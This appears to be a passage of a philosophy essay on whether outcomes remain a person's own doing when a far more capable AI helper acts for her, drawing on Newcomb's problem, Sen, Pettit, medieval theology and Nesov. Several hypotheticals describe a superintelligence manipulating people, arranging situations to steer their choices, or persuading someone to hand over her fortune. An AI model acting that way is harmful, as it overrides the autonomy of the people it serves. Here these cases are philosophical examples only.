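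The analogy also fails if the earner has seen the $250. Newcomb's player cannot see into the opaque box, so her choice is evidence about what is in it. Once the earner knows how much she has been given, doing nothing is no longer evidence of a larger gift. Even a one-boxer who goes by conditional probabilities would then expect to end up with $250 if she did nothing, so she would go to work.

### When the AI pays

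We can probably tell whether someone steers her own life without solving Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the AI waits until December, looks at what she has earned, and pays her whatever she needs to reach $1,000,000. Then everyone, including causal decision theorists, can agree that her total would be $1,000,000 for any earnings up to that amount, because earning less would cause the AI to pay her more.

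Suppose instead that the AI pays in January, based on a perfect forecast. It has the same aim, and for every way she might spend the year, it pays what it would have paid in December. It is hard to believe that the earlier payment gives her much more power over her finances. A causal decision theorist can insist that it does, since after January her work makes the difference between $250 and $1,000,000. I think this is correct, but she has this power only after the AI has taken account of how she will use it.

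We can make the same point without backtracking. The AI must base its forecast on something that already exists in January, such as her character or her plans. If she had been lazier, or had decided the previous autumn to take the year off, that would have caused the AI to forecast idleness and pay her more. Causal decision theorists don't object to such counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can think it rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, even though they think one-boxing itself is irrational.

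So, given the AI's payment, her total depends on whether she works, not on whether she was the sort of person who would work or on the plans she had made by January. The second speaker could base the complaint on this without bringing in Newcomb's problem. The complaint would then be narrower, because it would no longer imply that suddenly deciding in March to give up work would have left her with a million.

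Another reader of *Free to Optimize* proposed a different comparison, with how much money she would have made if the AI had not existed. She would have made $999,750, so the AI added only $250, and the reader concluded that the first speaker was right. This is a good measure of how much the AI helped, but not of how much she steered, because it changes the helper and leaves her choice as it was. By this test the flat gift and the exact total are again the same, since each helper added $1,000,000.

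### How finely to describe the outcome

A further objection from the comments is that the second speaker's counterfactual, even if correct, does not show a lack of dependence, because the person still chooses between two very different futures. If she pursues wealth, the AI gives her a pittance and she earns a fortune. If she does nothing, the AI gives her a fortune and she lives in idleness.

The objector adds that someone who doesn't care how she becomes wealthy can hardly care how the AI decided what to pay her. This challenges the second speaker, who defends caring about how the AI decides by saying that people sometimes care how they achieve an outcome as well as the outcome itself. The second speaker says that someone trying to cure cancer should not mind who finds the cure, but that making a fortune by one's own efforts is different. Yet if a person cares how she achieves an outcome,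 then part of what she cares about did depend on her choice.

Whether the outcome depends on her choice varies with how we describe it. Suppose again that she could earn anything up to $1,200,000, and that the payments respond to what she earns:

| Outcome | No helper | Floor | Flat gift | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having at least $1,000,000 | Depends on her work | Does not depend | Does not depend | Does not depend |
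| The size of her total | Depends | Depends only above $1,000,000 | Depends | Does not depend |
| How much of it she earned | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |

With the flat gift, the outcome depends on her choice only if the outcome is the size of her total. If all she wanted was to be a millionaire, the gift leaves her as little to do as the other two helpers do. But a detailed enough description makes almost any outcome depend on almost any choice. A passenger on a night train to Vienna can sleep or read, and arriving rested is different from arriving with a finished novel. She has no say in whether the train goes to Vienna, so it would be perverse to say she is steering it just because her arrival would have been slightly different if she had slept.

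Decision theory usually describes outcomes in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about, an assumption Gallow sets out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. We could do the same here and leave out only the details that make no difference to the person. The helper that ensures an exact total has then taken over the whole outcome for someone who cares only about money, but not for someone who also cares about doing a year's honest work.

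This does not settle the second speaker's complaint, however. The earner might care about how much money she has, whether she works, and whether her work makes a difference to how much money she has. Under the exact total, she controls only whether she works. If she also wanted her work to make a difference to the total, she has lost that whichever future she chooses.

The sensible response to the objection is to say which part of her future depends on her, rather than ask whether the whole of it does. She directs how she spends the year and where her money comes from. On the reading in which the payment can vary, she does not direct how much money she ends up with. The claim that her life is, or is not, her own doing is true only if it specifies which part it is about.

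### What dependence implies for autonomy, control and responsibility

Of the three, control is closest to what the dependence function describes, but it requires slightly more than dependence. Whether a gambler wins at roulette depends on which number she bets on, but she does not control whether she wins. She would also need some idea of which choice leads to which result. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky's description of living by one's own strength requires that a person be able to understand some of the relation between her actions and their consequences. This is one reason he prefers a world of stable rules that people can understand.

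What the person believes about the helper affects her reasons to act, even when it does not affect what she steers. Lewis called a complete account of how the things someone cares about depend on her present acts a *dependency hypothesis*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his version of causal decision theory weights the value of an act under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis:

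expected utility of act *A* = Σᵢ P(*K*ᵢ) × U(*K*ᵢ and *A*)

Suppose the earner knows that an AI will pay her in December, but thinks it equally likely to make a flat gift or to ensure an exact total. Earning $999,750 would add that much to her total in the first case and nothing in the second, so her expected gain is $499,875. That may well be a good enough reason to work. But if the AI is in fact ensuring an exact total, she controls only her own timetable, and her reasonable belief does not change this.

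Autonomy is less closely connected with how much an outcome depends on the person's choice. A helper that fixes someone's total income takes one matter out of her hands, but she may still judge everything else by her own values, and she may have asked for the arrangement after careful thought. Sometimes she is even freer when her income depends less on her choices. Without a helper, it depends entirely on her work, and if she has no savings, she may have to take a job she despises. If the helper guarantees her income, it hardly depends on her at all, and she can turn the job down. The dependence view is right that she controls her bank balance less with the helper, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she governs less of her life.

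A person can be to blame for a death that would have happened whatever she did, as in the firing squad case, and Harry Frankfurt's cases of agents who stand by without intervening raise further doubts about whether responsibility requires dependence. Dependence may do better at picking out which outcomes a person has to answer for. Suppose the earner made her $999,750 by fraud, and her helper would have brought her total to exactly $1,999,750 in any case. The fraud made her no richer than honesty would have, but her victims would have kept their money if she had been honest, and it is their losses that she has to answer for.

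## The view that self-direction is control by the person's preferences

An unconscious patient's doctors think a certain treatment would improve her chances of recovery, but they withhold it because they know she would not want it. In 1983, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used a similar case to argue that such doctors serve the patient's liberty, even though she neither acts nor chooses. The philosopher Philip Pettit quotes Sen's conclusion in *Capability and Freedom* (2001): "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate."

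The preference view extends this idea to whose doing an outcome is, holding that an outcome is a person's own if her preference is decisive. On this view, someone with a far more capable helper could leave all the work to the helper and still direct the result. But Sen and Pettit offer accounts of freedom, and it is a further claim that what a person freely gets is also something she has done.

### Choosing and preferring

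Sen came to the subject through his 1970 theorem, the "liberal paradox", which concerns rules for combining individual preferences into a ranking for society. He proved that no such rule can produce a consistent ranking from every possible set of preferences, respect every unanimous preference, and make at least two people decisive about matters in their personal spheres. The theorem raised the question of what "decisive" means.

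Pettit distinguishes two readings. A person has *decisive choice* between A and B if her choice determines which happens. She has *decisive preference* if her choice determines the outcome or, when she doesn't get to choose, what she would have chosen determines it. The unconscious patient has decisive preference without decisive choice. Sen's theorem holds on both readings, but he and Pettit think the broader one gives the better account of freedom. Pettit adds that what the person would have chosen must reflect a disposition she really has. Doctors who did what a wiser version of the patient would have chosen would not give the patient any power.

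Sen (1985), in *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, draws a related contrast between effective power and procedural control. People have effective power if they get the results they would choose, whatever the mechanism. They have procedural control if they operate the mechanism themselves. If a helper does someone's shopping and buys exactly what she would have bought, she has effective power over the purchases, but the helper has procedural control.

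In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen also separates *realised agency success*, in which a person's aims are achieved, from *instrumental agency success*, in which they are achieved through her own efforts. Suppose a parent wants the council to replace the lead pipes in a school. If the council does so before hearing from her, she has only realised success. Her preference was not decisive, because the council's decision had nothing to do with it. But decisive preference requires less than instrumental success, because a preference can be decisive without any effort from the person who has it.

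Some aims, however, require the person's own effort. If the earner in the $250 case wants to make a million dollars entirely by her own work, the AI's gift defeats her aim. If she only wants to have a million dollars, the same gift fulfills it. On the preference view, then, whether the outcome is self-directed depends on her contribution only if she cares about contributing.

### The charge of athleticism

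The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Sen's picture of a good life was too strenuous, and called it "athletic". Sen assesses how well off people are by their *capabilities*, their real opportunities to do and be things such as being healthy or well nourished. Cohen objected in 1993 that this neglects benefits people get without doing anything. *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon, 2015) gives the examples of babies, who are nourished without exercising any capability, and adults who owe their health to living where there is no malaria.

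Pettit accepts that the charge of demanding constant effort would damage the preference view if it were accurate, but thinks it confuses choice with preference. Sen replied that he had never intended any athleticism. He had already pointed out that police who prevent street crime serve the liberty of people who don't want to be mugged, even though the police exercise the control. Similarly, someone who would rather be given a million dollars than work for it can spend the year in a hammock while her helper provides the money, and her preference can still be decisive. This seems a sufficient answer to the charge.

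Begon defends the emphasis on control differently, as a goal for public policy rather than an account of well-being. Being free of malaria can make someone's life better even if she had no say in it, but a government that respects people as agents should still give them a say. No individual can decide whether a whole region has malaria without taking that decision away from everyone else, so Begon would let the affected group decide democratically. If a helper proposed to raise the income of an entire town, the residents could likewise vote on the proposal, with no single resident able to block it.

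Cohen also objected that Sen finds freedom in cases where people merely happen to get what they want, and this objection is harder to answer.

### Getting what she wants because she wants it

Pettit agrees that it is not enough for a person to get what she wants, even routinely; she must get it because she wants it. He thinks the police example can meet this condition. If the police stopped acting on her wish for safe streets, they would also be ignoring other citizens, who would force them to change. But this defence works only because nearly everyone shares her wish. Other citizens would not force the police to act on someone's wish that they stay out of her street.

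A person's preferences can control a helper in several ways. The helper might follow her instructions, or guess what she wants under threat of dismissal. It might even pay no attention to her, as long as she would step in if she disliked the results. Pettit calls this last kind of control *virtual*, in contrast to *active* control, in which the preference guides what happens. Suppose a man chooses the radio station every morning to suit himself, and his wife likes what he picks. If he chose something she disliked, she would change it, so she has virtual control of the radio even though she never touches it. Pettit's later chapter, *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009), treats the distinction between active and virtual control as independent of whether control works directly, through choices, or indirectly.

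Virtual control is a plausible kind of control, but it probably doesn't make an outcome the person's own doing. The wife is like the father behind his daughter's bicycle, who may have the ride under control although his daughter is the one riding.

Yudkowsky's story does not specify whether the AI aims for a million because the earner wants that much or simply has this aim for her. We can compare an AI that has its own aim with a helper that follows her wishes, assuming for now that she cannot refuse money or give it away:

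| What she wants | Helper with its own aim of a million | Helper that follows her wishes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $1,000,000 | She earns $999,750 and ends up with $1,000,000 | She earns $999,750 and ends up with $1,000,000 |
| To live on $200,000 | She earns $200,000 and ends up with $1,000,000 | She earns $200,000 and keeps just that |
| Only money she has earned | She earns $999,750 and ends up with $1,000,000 | She earns $999,750 and keeps just that |

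If she wants a million, both helpers make the same payment and she ends up with the same total. But her preference is decisive only with the helper that follows her wishes, because only that helper would have acted differently if she had wanted something else.

That helper also shows how the preference view differs from the dependence view. As long as she wants a million, it will make sure she has a million, however little she works. If she told the helper what she wanted, a defender of the dependence view could count telling it as a choice on which her total depends. But Yudkowsky's AI knows her mind well enough that she might not need to tell it anything. In that case, her preference affects her total even though nothing she does affects it.

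The unconscious patient is in a similar position if her doctors have inferred her wishes from what they know of her. They seem to have respected her freedom, but it would be odd to say that she refused the treatment, whereas she would have refused it by signing a form beforehand. This suggests that a decisive preference can make a person free with respect to an outcome without making the outcome something she did.

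### Wanting to be poor

Pettit holds that a person's preference between A and B is decisive only if she would get whichever one she preferred. Otherwise, as Isaiah Berlin noticed, people could become free just by changing what they want. For example, a prisoner could free himself by learning to prefer his cell.

Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, criticises economists for judging a range of affordable options only by the one the consumer picks, as standard consumer theory does. If all the other options disappeared, the theory would count her as no worse off. Sen argues that how much freedom someone has is a separate question from how much it contributes to her well-being. Losing options she would never have taken might do her little harm and still leave her less free.

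Suppose the earner decides to join a religious order and wants to own nothing. The top-up helper pays her more the less she earns, but she can still be as poor as she likes if she can refuse the money or give it away. If the helper replaces whatever she gives away, she is stuck with her fortune, much as the prisoner is stuck in his cell.

With the flat gift, she can still be poor if she is able to give the money away. A helper that insists on an exact total would have to stop her from giving money away or replace what she gives. The dependence functions omit this possibility because they vary only what she earns. If they also included her power to refuse help, they would show that a floor can leave her with considerable control even if she could never earn enough to rise above it.

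A helper that forces wealth on people in her position takes something away from them, even though most of them would keep the money. Sen's distinction explains why. The helper may leave them as well off as they would be with the power to refuse, but they would have been rich even if they had wanted to be poor, so their preference is not why they are rich.

### Living on someone's favour

Pettit also thinks a preference is not fully decisive if it has effect only because a powerful agent allows it to. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. They get plentiful food, excellent teachers, and treatment abroad when they are seriously ill. They can accept or refuse any of this as they prefer, and the ruler will probably go on paying. Yet Pettit thinks they lack an important kind of freedom, because nothing obliges the ruler to continue.

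Pettit argues that if a master's favour were enough for freedom, people whose masters obstruct them could become free by learning to flatter the masters or hide from them. He finds this as implausible as the idea that the prisoner could free himself by coming to like his cell.

Pettit's example in later work is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. As Qizilbash explains in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Nora can do almost anything that the customs of her time allow, because her husband Torvald is indulgent. But he could stop her whenever he liked, so on Pettit's view she is not free. Pettit calls Torvald's power over her *domination*, meaning a power to interfere without having to be guided by her interests. He calls the tradition that opposes it "republican", after the Roman Republic.

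Yudkowsky's AI is in the same position as the oil-rich ruler, because nothing in the story obliges it to pay. The timing of the payment matters here too. If the AI pays in January and cannot take the money back, the earner doesn't need its goodwill to keep what she has. But if she takes the year off expecting it to pay in December, she depends on its goodwill until then. Even the helper that follows her wishes fails Pettit's test if it could stop following them at will.

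Pettit thinks that freedom to refuse a benefit and freedom from dependence on favour usually go together. An agent that can stop people opting out of a benefit can presumably also stop them opting in. For example, a helper that can make someone rich against her will can probably also make her poor.

Sen does not accept the favour test as a general test of freedom. Qizilbash describes Sen's reply to Pettit, which uses three versions of a disabled woman's situation. In the first, nobody helps her and she cannot leave her house. In the second, volunteers always help her out of goodwill, so she can go out whenever she likes. In the third, well-paid servants have to obey her, and she can again go out whenever she likes. On Pettit's view, she is unfree in the first and second cases. Sen thinks this overlooks the freedom to move around that the volunteers give her.

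Sen seems right about this, at least for a particular outing. If the woman decides to visit the harbour and the volunteers take her there, she has decided where to go just as much as if servants had taken her. The difference is that with servants she could also count on going out next week. So the favour test is better at showing whether someone has a lasting power to direct her life than whether she directed one outcome. If the helper paid a million dollars because the earner wanted it, the payment could be due to her preference this year even if the helper might lose interest next year.

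### Does an unused power take anything away?

Some theorists of liberty think unused power does not by itself take away freedom. On the pure negative view, as Moen (2023) calls it in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her from doing it. The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold views of this kind. Torvald's ability to stop Nora from going out does not prevent her from going out. It can affect her overall freedom only through the probability that he will interfere.

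Pettit replies that this view allows "liberation by ingratiation". On this view, Nora would become freer if flattering Torvald made him less likely to interfere.

Kramer answers with an example in which a bully called Barry stops Ernest from eating an apple but will let him eat it later if he grovels first. Ernest was free all along to grovel and then eat the apple, so grovelling does not give him a new freedom. But he cannot eat the apple without grovelling. Since a person's overall freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to her, Barry has reduced Ernest's freedom. The reduction comes from what Barry would do if Ernest refused to grovel, not merely from Barry's strength.

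This is a good reply to the point about flattery, but it does not cover a master who wants no flattery and would never interfere. Carter and Kramer can say that such a master does not reduce his servant's freedom. Republicans say that the servant still acts by permission. Pettit adds that when reformers such as Jeremy Bentham adopted freedom as non-interference, they could regard the wives and servants of kindly masters as free, and so avoid demanding major changes to the law of marriage and employment. Pettit's point is a strong reason to want laws that don't rely on kindness, but a weaker argument that the kindly master's servant is unfree to do any particular thing.

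In practice, the two sides may want much the same laws. Moen points out that reliable legal rights make interference less probable, which is what negative theorists want. These rights also help people pass Pettit's "eyeball test", which is being able to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Moen thinks the two ideals conflict only if republicans demand more protection than this and restrict what people can do in order to provide it.

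### Whether a much weaker person can pass the favour test

Several critics of republicanism have complained that everyone would fail the favour test if it required interference to be impossible. Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner reply that the test requires only that nobody can interfere with impunity. Pettit also allows that independence from favour comes in degrees.

So a person does not have to be as strong as her helper for her preferences to control the outcome. A patient under general anaesthetic is almost powerless against her surgeon, but if he ignores her wishes, the hospital can dismiss him and she can sue. The servants in Sen's third case are physically more capable than the woman they carry, but they have to obey her.

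These protections depend on someone who can penalize the stronger party. Moen notes that the law relies on the wills of officials, and that the norms constraining those officials can change. Pettit answers that citizens must stay vigilant and resist officials who stop serving the common interest. That may be enough when the officials are no more capable than the citizens, but it is less reassuring if the helper is far more capable than the person, the officials and the other citizens together, because a penalty might not deter the helper.

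For such a helper, the better safeguard would be to remove its power to withdraw its help. For example, it could pay the money in advance into an account that only the earner controls. This works for money if the helper really can't get at the account, but it would not work for help that she needs every day and that nobody else can give.

A helper might also have such a settled character that it would never withdraw. This does not satisfy Pettit, who distinguishes interference that is improbable from interference that is not within an agent's power. One could reply that an agent incapable of wanting to withdraw does not have that power in any sense that matters. But people might say the same of an exceptionally kind master. The example of the oil-rich ruler does not settle the matter, because he acts on a whim rather than from a settled character.

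### What decisive preference implies for autonomy, control and responsibility

The preference view fits autonomy better than it fits control or responsibility. It explains why the poet who lives on a relative's money can govern her own life, and what is wrong with forcing a fortune on someone who wants to be poor. But autonomy also depends on where the preference came from. When Nora leaves Torvald, she tells him that she came to share his tastes, or pretended to. If a helper had shaped her tastes, satisfying them would be poor evidence that she governed her own life. Begon therefore adds conditions on how people form their preferences, such as knowing the relevant facts and not being coerced.

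A preference can decide an outcome even when the person isn't in control of that preference. For example, a helper might bring a drinker whisky whenever he craves it. In a case of Pettit's that Moen describes, a drinker instead gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. When he asks for it that evening, she refuses. Pettit thinks this leaves him free, because she is doing as he instructed. The friend gives the drinker more control over his drinking than the helper does, even though the helper satisfies the stronger craving. So besides following someone's preferences, a helper has to know which of them she wants it to follow.

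Responsibility seems to require more than a preference. Suppose the earner hates a competitor, and her helper notices this and ruins him because that is what she wants. If she had no idea that the helper would act on such a wish, we might think less of her for having it, but we would blame the helper for the man's ruin. If she knew what the helper was likely to do and could have told it to leave him alone, she would share the blame. Her preference is the same and equally decisive in both cases. She is responsible in the second because she could have stopped the helper but kept quiet.

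## The view that one outcome can come wholly from two agents

The two-source view holds that an outcome can come wholly from the person and also wholly from her helper. It treats the outcome the way we treat blame. If the earner knowingly lets her helper ruin a competitor, we can hold her fully to blame without excusing the helper at all. Contribution shares, by contrast, add up to 100%, so giving one agent more leaves less for the other.

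This view doesn't fit the $250 case very well, because $999,750 came from one agent and $250 from the other. It fits better when both agents work on the same thing. Suppose the earner designs chairs, a very capable machine builds them, and they sell for $1,000,000. The chairs require both her designs and the machine, so no particular dollar came from only one of them. Theologians argued for centuries about a helper of this sort, one that contributes to everything anyone does.

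### God, the flame and the kettle

According to *God's General Concurrence with Secondary Causes* (Freddoso 1994), medieval Christian thinkers took up the subject mainly because they wondered what God contributes to sinful actions. They agreed that God created the world and keeps it in existence, but disagreed about what this leaves for creatures to do. Freddoso (1991) illustrates the main positions with the example of a gas flame under a kettle.

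According to *occasionalism*, God alone heats the water, having decided to do so whenever a flame is close enough, and the flame does nothing. The seventeenth-century philosopher Nicolas Malebranche held this view of people as well as flames. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Occasionalism* gives the example of someone who decides to look out of an office window. God turns his head, and the decision is only the occasion for God to do so. Malebranche did leave people something to contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolas Malebranche* reports that he thought they are free to "consent" to certain motives.

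An occasional cause matters to the outcome without helping to produce it. Freddoso (1988), in *Medieval Aristotelianism and the Case against Secondary Causation in Nature*, describes the theologian Gabriel Biel's definition, under which the effect would not have come about in the same way without the occasional cause, but does not result from any power of that cause. If a flame is only an occasional cause of heating, for example, God could just as easily have decided to cool whatever is near it.

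An outcome can therefore depend on an occasional cause that contributes nothing to producing it. Suppose a billionaire pays a woman $4,000 for each day she turns up at an empty office, and she goes on 250 days in a year. Her $1,000,000 total depends entirely on how often she went, so on the dependence view, it is her doing. But she did nothing to produce the money, and we would hardly say she made a million dollars by her own work.

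*Mere conservationism* gives creatures a much larger causal role. The Dominican theologian Durandus defended it in the early fourteenth century. On this view, the flame heats the water by its own power, and God causes the heat only remotely, by keeping the flame and its power in existence. Similarly, someone who donates a kidney to a friend contributes remotely to whatever the friend does afterwards.

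*Concurrentism* lies between the two. The flame really heats the water and determines that the effect is heat rather than something else, but it can do this only if God acts with it at the same moment. God and the flame are both immediate causes of the heat. Thomas Aquinas held this view in the thirteenth century, as did the Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez in the sixteenth.

Suárez and Durandus both believed that God directly sustains everything, and one of Suárez's arguments starts from that belief. If a thing needs God's direct action to stay in existence, it surely needs it just as much when it begins to exist. Durandus could answer that the flame is enough while it is acting, and that God takes over once it stops. But Freddoso points out that created things also help to keep other things in existence, as food and air do for us. If a created cause makes God's direct action unnecessary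 when it produces something, it should also do so when it preserves something. Durandus would then have to give up the belief he shared with Suárez.

Suárez and another Jesuit, Luis de Molina, also appealed to the biblical story of three young men who came out of a furnace unharmed. If fire burns by its own power alone, God must have shielded the men or counteracted the fire, whereas if fire needs God's cooperation to burn, God only had to withhold that cooperation. The Jesuits thought having to struggle against a created thing such as fire was beneath God. Freddoso agrees, but sees no easy way to convince anyone who doesn't.

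Neither argument applies to a machine that builds chairs, because the machine doesn't keep its owner in existence or give her the power to draw. The only part of concurrentism that might apply to ordinary helpers is its account of how two agents can produce one effect.

### One effect without parts

In *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas considers the objection that if God produces a whole effect, nothing remains for the creature to produce. He replies that "the whole effect is produced by both, though in different ways", rather than part of it by each. He compares this to the use of a tool. For example, we can attribute a sawn plank wholly to the saw and also wholly to the carpenter.

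The comparison shows that one outcome can be attributed wholly to each of two agents. But it makes self-direction harder to defend, because in Aquinas's version the creature corresponds to the saw, and nobody thinks the saw directed the work.

Durandus pressed concurrentists to say what the "different ways" are. He considered the answer that God makes the matter of a new animal, while its parents supply the form that makes it an animal of their kind. Freddoso, who uses an armadillo as the example, agrees with Durandus that this answer fails. It divides the armadillo into two effects and assigns one to each agent, much as the $250 case divides into two payments, so it doesn't explain how God also produces what the parents produce.

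A better answer is that God accounts for why the animal exists at all, and its parents account for why it is an armadillo. These are two facts about one animal, so they don't divide it into parts. Durandus objected that existing and being alive are the same thing under different descriptions, so they don't need different causes.

Freddoso replies that we often trace different features of one effect to different causes. If he draws a square on a blackboard with blue chalk, the line is blue because of the chalk and square because of him, but there is only one line. In another of his examples, a room starts at 60°F. A heater alone would warm it to 85°F, and a cooling unit alone would cool it to 50°F. Together they bring it to 75°F. The room is at 75°F rather than 85°F because of the cooling unit, and rather than 50°F because of the heater.

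On the same approach, the chair designer is in a better position than the saw. The machine is the reason there is a chair at all, but she is the reason it is a rocking chair with a high back. She directed what kind of thing the machine made, even if she never touched the wood.

However, Freddoso admits that he can't yet say exactly what makes a feature traceable to one cause rather than another. His examples are convincing because we know what would have happened with white chalk, or with the cooling unit switched off. The dependence view relies on this kind of fact. The two-source view may be right that the whole chair comes from both agents, but it still seems to need counterfactuals to establish which agent the high back is traceable to.

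### Whether the second cause is redundant

The machine could probably design better chairs than the earner can, so her drawings might seem superfluous even though it follows them. Aquinas discusses a similar objection, that it is pointless for two agents to do what one could do alone. According to the objection, if either God's power or the flame's is enough to heat the water, the other is redundant.

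Aquinas answers that God isn't redundant, because the flame has no power to heat except through God. He says God could have heated the water without the flame but, out of generosity, wanted creatures to resemble their maker by being causes as well as by existing. He also argues against occasionalism that a wise agent would not fill the world with things that do nothing, and that natural science would be impossible if things had no effects of their own from which we could learn their natures.

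A grandfather who could bake faster alone might let his granddaughter knead the dough. He could have made bread without her, but he chose to make this loaf in a way that depends on her kneading. Given that choice, her work is not redundant.

Freddoso uses a similar distinction to explain why concurrence isn't overdetermination. God could have made the armadillo alone, but he would have been acting in a different way. When God concurs with the parents, his help doesn't exist apart from what they do, and they can do nothing without it. Freddoso concludes that God and the creature perform a single action and together make up one total cause. He compares them to two people who lift the back of a car that neither could have moved alone.

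If God and a creature both produce an effect, each seems to be only part of its cause. Durandus thought it unworthy of God to say this about him. Freddoso finds it harmless, since God's contribution is incomplete only in that God leaves something for the creature to do. Suárez preferred to say that God and the creature are each an entire cause within their own order.

Freddoso's answer is easier to understand, but it makes concurrence a form of joint causation. "Wholly from both" then means that the effect can't be divided into parts, not that either agent was enough to produce it. Suárez's wording keeps a stronger claim, but he relies on the difference between a creator and a creature. It's not obvious that a woman and her machine belong to comparably different orders, however much more capable the machine is.

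### Whether God shares the blame

If every human action also comes wholly from God, so does every murder. Some theologians tried to avoid this conclusion by holding that the will can do evil by itself but needs God's help to do good. Freddoso cites Albert the Great, who reported in the thirteenth century that this opinion had almost vanished from the lecture halls and that many considered it heretical. Its opponents argued that something that can't keep itself in existence can hardly act by itself.

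Concurrentists answered that a sin is a defective action, and that the defect has its own source. A man with a deformed leg can walk because he has the power of movement, but he limps because of the deformity. Likewise, God explains why the action occurs at all, and the sinner's will explains why it is defective. If the earner designs a chair with legs that are too thin and the machine builds it exactly as specified, the fault is in her design.

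This would excuse a machine that couldn't tell the legs were too thin. If it knew the chair would collapse under someone and built it anyway, we would blame it as well, even though the fault came from her. Theologians think God knows everything, and if Suárez and Molina are right about the furnace, God could stop any murder by withholding cooperation. So even if the defect comes from the murderer alone, concurrentists still have to explain why God cooperates.

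Mere conservationists face the same problem, because their God could stop a murderer by ceasing to keep him in existence. Both sides must explain why God would permit the murder, and identifying who caused which aspect of it doesn't explain that.

Occasionalists face a harsher version of the objection. Molina charged that if creatures bring about nothing, nobody deserves praise or blame. Freddoso thinks this is unfair, because he has found no important occasionalist who meant to deny free choice. Malebranche appealed to human freedom to argue that God isn't responsible for human error. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolas Malebranche* explains, if people couldn't help accepting whatever seemed true, their errors would apparently come from God, who made them that way. But people can turn their attention elsewhere and look further before they accept something as true.

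### Nesov's version without God

Nesov (2024), in *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, starts from physics instead of God. Everything a person does obeys physical law, yet she still decides what to do. Nesov thinks she would still decide in a world run by a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, even if it could simulate her and predict every choice. He compares this to a compiled program. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, and the meaning of the original program still determines what the computer does, even if someone has deleted the original.

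*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (Nesov, 2025) extends this to a machine that carries out people's decisions for them, perhaps without their knowledge. A person's actions are hers only if she has influence over them, but she doesn't lose that influence just because something else also influences, foresees or performs them. Suppose the machine works out which chair the earner would have designed and builds it before she starts drawing. On Nesov's view, the design can still be her decision.

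The second speaker in Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* agrees with Nesov about physics but not about machines, because a machine might settle the outcome before the person can. Another of Nesov's posts, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, suggests an answer. A superintelligence can aim not to coerce people, and it could then optimise the world without taking their decisions from them. This is reasonable, but people's decisions then remain theirs only as long as the machine has the right aims, whereas physics has no aims that could change.

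Nesov also considers a machine that shows someone a formal proof of what she will do. If she is shown a proof that she will take the train, she can take the bus instead, in which case the proof was not valid. The proof could be the reason for her trip only if she is disposed to do whatever such proofs predict. A commenter objects that the machine could search for a proof that she would act on after reading it. Nesov replies that people can refuse to be moved by proofs. That protects people who do refuse, but it doesn't show that everyone would.

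### The condition that she is not overwritten

Nesov accepts that a superintelligence could destroy a person's power to decide. To make decisions, she has to exist in surroundings where she can function. It could also turn her into something else by force, manipulation or social pressure, and the resulting person's decisions would not be hers.

The condition is easy to state for a computer program, because a computer that departs from the program's instructions is no longer running that program. It is harder to state for a human being, because different experiences would lead the same person to very different decisions, and no single path is obviously correct.

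Nesov therefore considers all possible histories of a person's life, under every influence she might meet. Her decisions differ from one history to another, but the whole collection doesn't depend on which one actually happens. He then sets aside the histories in which something rewrites her mind. Some of the remaining histories contain no superintelligences or brilliant swindlers, and in others she gradually becomes better at thinking through harmless means. Her decisions across these histories, taken together, show which decisions are legitimately hers.

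For example, suppose a machine talks the earner into giving it her fortune. If she would have kept the money in nearly all the histories without such persuasion, the gift is not legitimately her decision, even though she signed the papers.

The obvious difficulty is telling which histories are free of interference. Nesov would leave this mostly to the decisions the person makes within the histories, and he expects the process to settle on a stable answer. But we would need to know which histories to trust before we could consult her in them, and she might reach different answers depending on where we began. Nesov doesn't claim to have worked out the details, but he thinks this would be a firmer basis than whatever people ask for when they face a superintelligence directly.

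Nesov also concludes that a superintelligence can't make her decisions for her. It can carry them out, but if it helps too much in making them, they stop being hers. A commenter worries that people will defer to machines anyway and never develop the skills that free choice requires. Nesov replies that he is only arguing that human decisions don't become unnecessary by default. This doesn't resolve the worry, since people can neglect decisions that remain necessary.

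### Whoever chooses the circumstances

Several readers of the 2024 post think it overlooks an easier way to control people. Someone who puts a kettle on a lit stove controls whether the water boils without directing how the heat moves through it. Similarly, a machine that can predict how a person would respond to any situation can choose a response and arrange the situation that will produce it. Another reader says that the immediate cause of the person's action is still inside her, but the ultimate cause is now the machine.

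Nesov replies that when a machine's manipulation overpowers a person, she is no longer there to make her decisions, and they don't become the machine's. If the machine considers only what she does in one contrived situation, it misses how she behaves as a whole, so the response it gets doesn't show what she would decide.

One reader asks what the "you" is that disappears. A cult leader's follower still chooses to obey and could change his mind tomorrow. The same reader imagines a superintelligence that helps a woman find a spouse by making a self-driving taxi bump into her car when she and another suitable person are both ready to meet someone. It would be very strange to say that the collision replaced her with somebody else.

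Nesov's histories don't help much here either. Her decision to marry him would be rare among them, because in most of them the couple would never have met. But this is true of most marriages that began by chance, and we still think those people chose each other. It seems better to say that she decided to marry him and that the machine decided she would have the opportunity. A two-source theorist can naturally say this, but it also grants the readers' point that the machine had control over whether she married him.

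### How the two versions differ

In another chapter of *The Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas traces every movement of the will back to God as the first to will anything. He can say this without making God a rival because he thinks God gives the will its power to act. But people can already decide without Nesov's superintelligence, so if it intervenes in their decisions, it may be replacing them.

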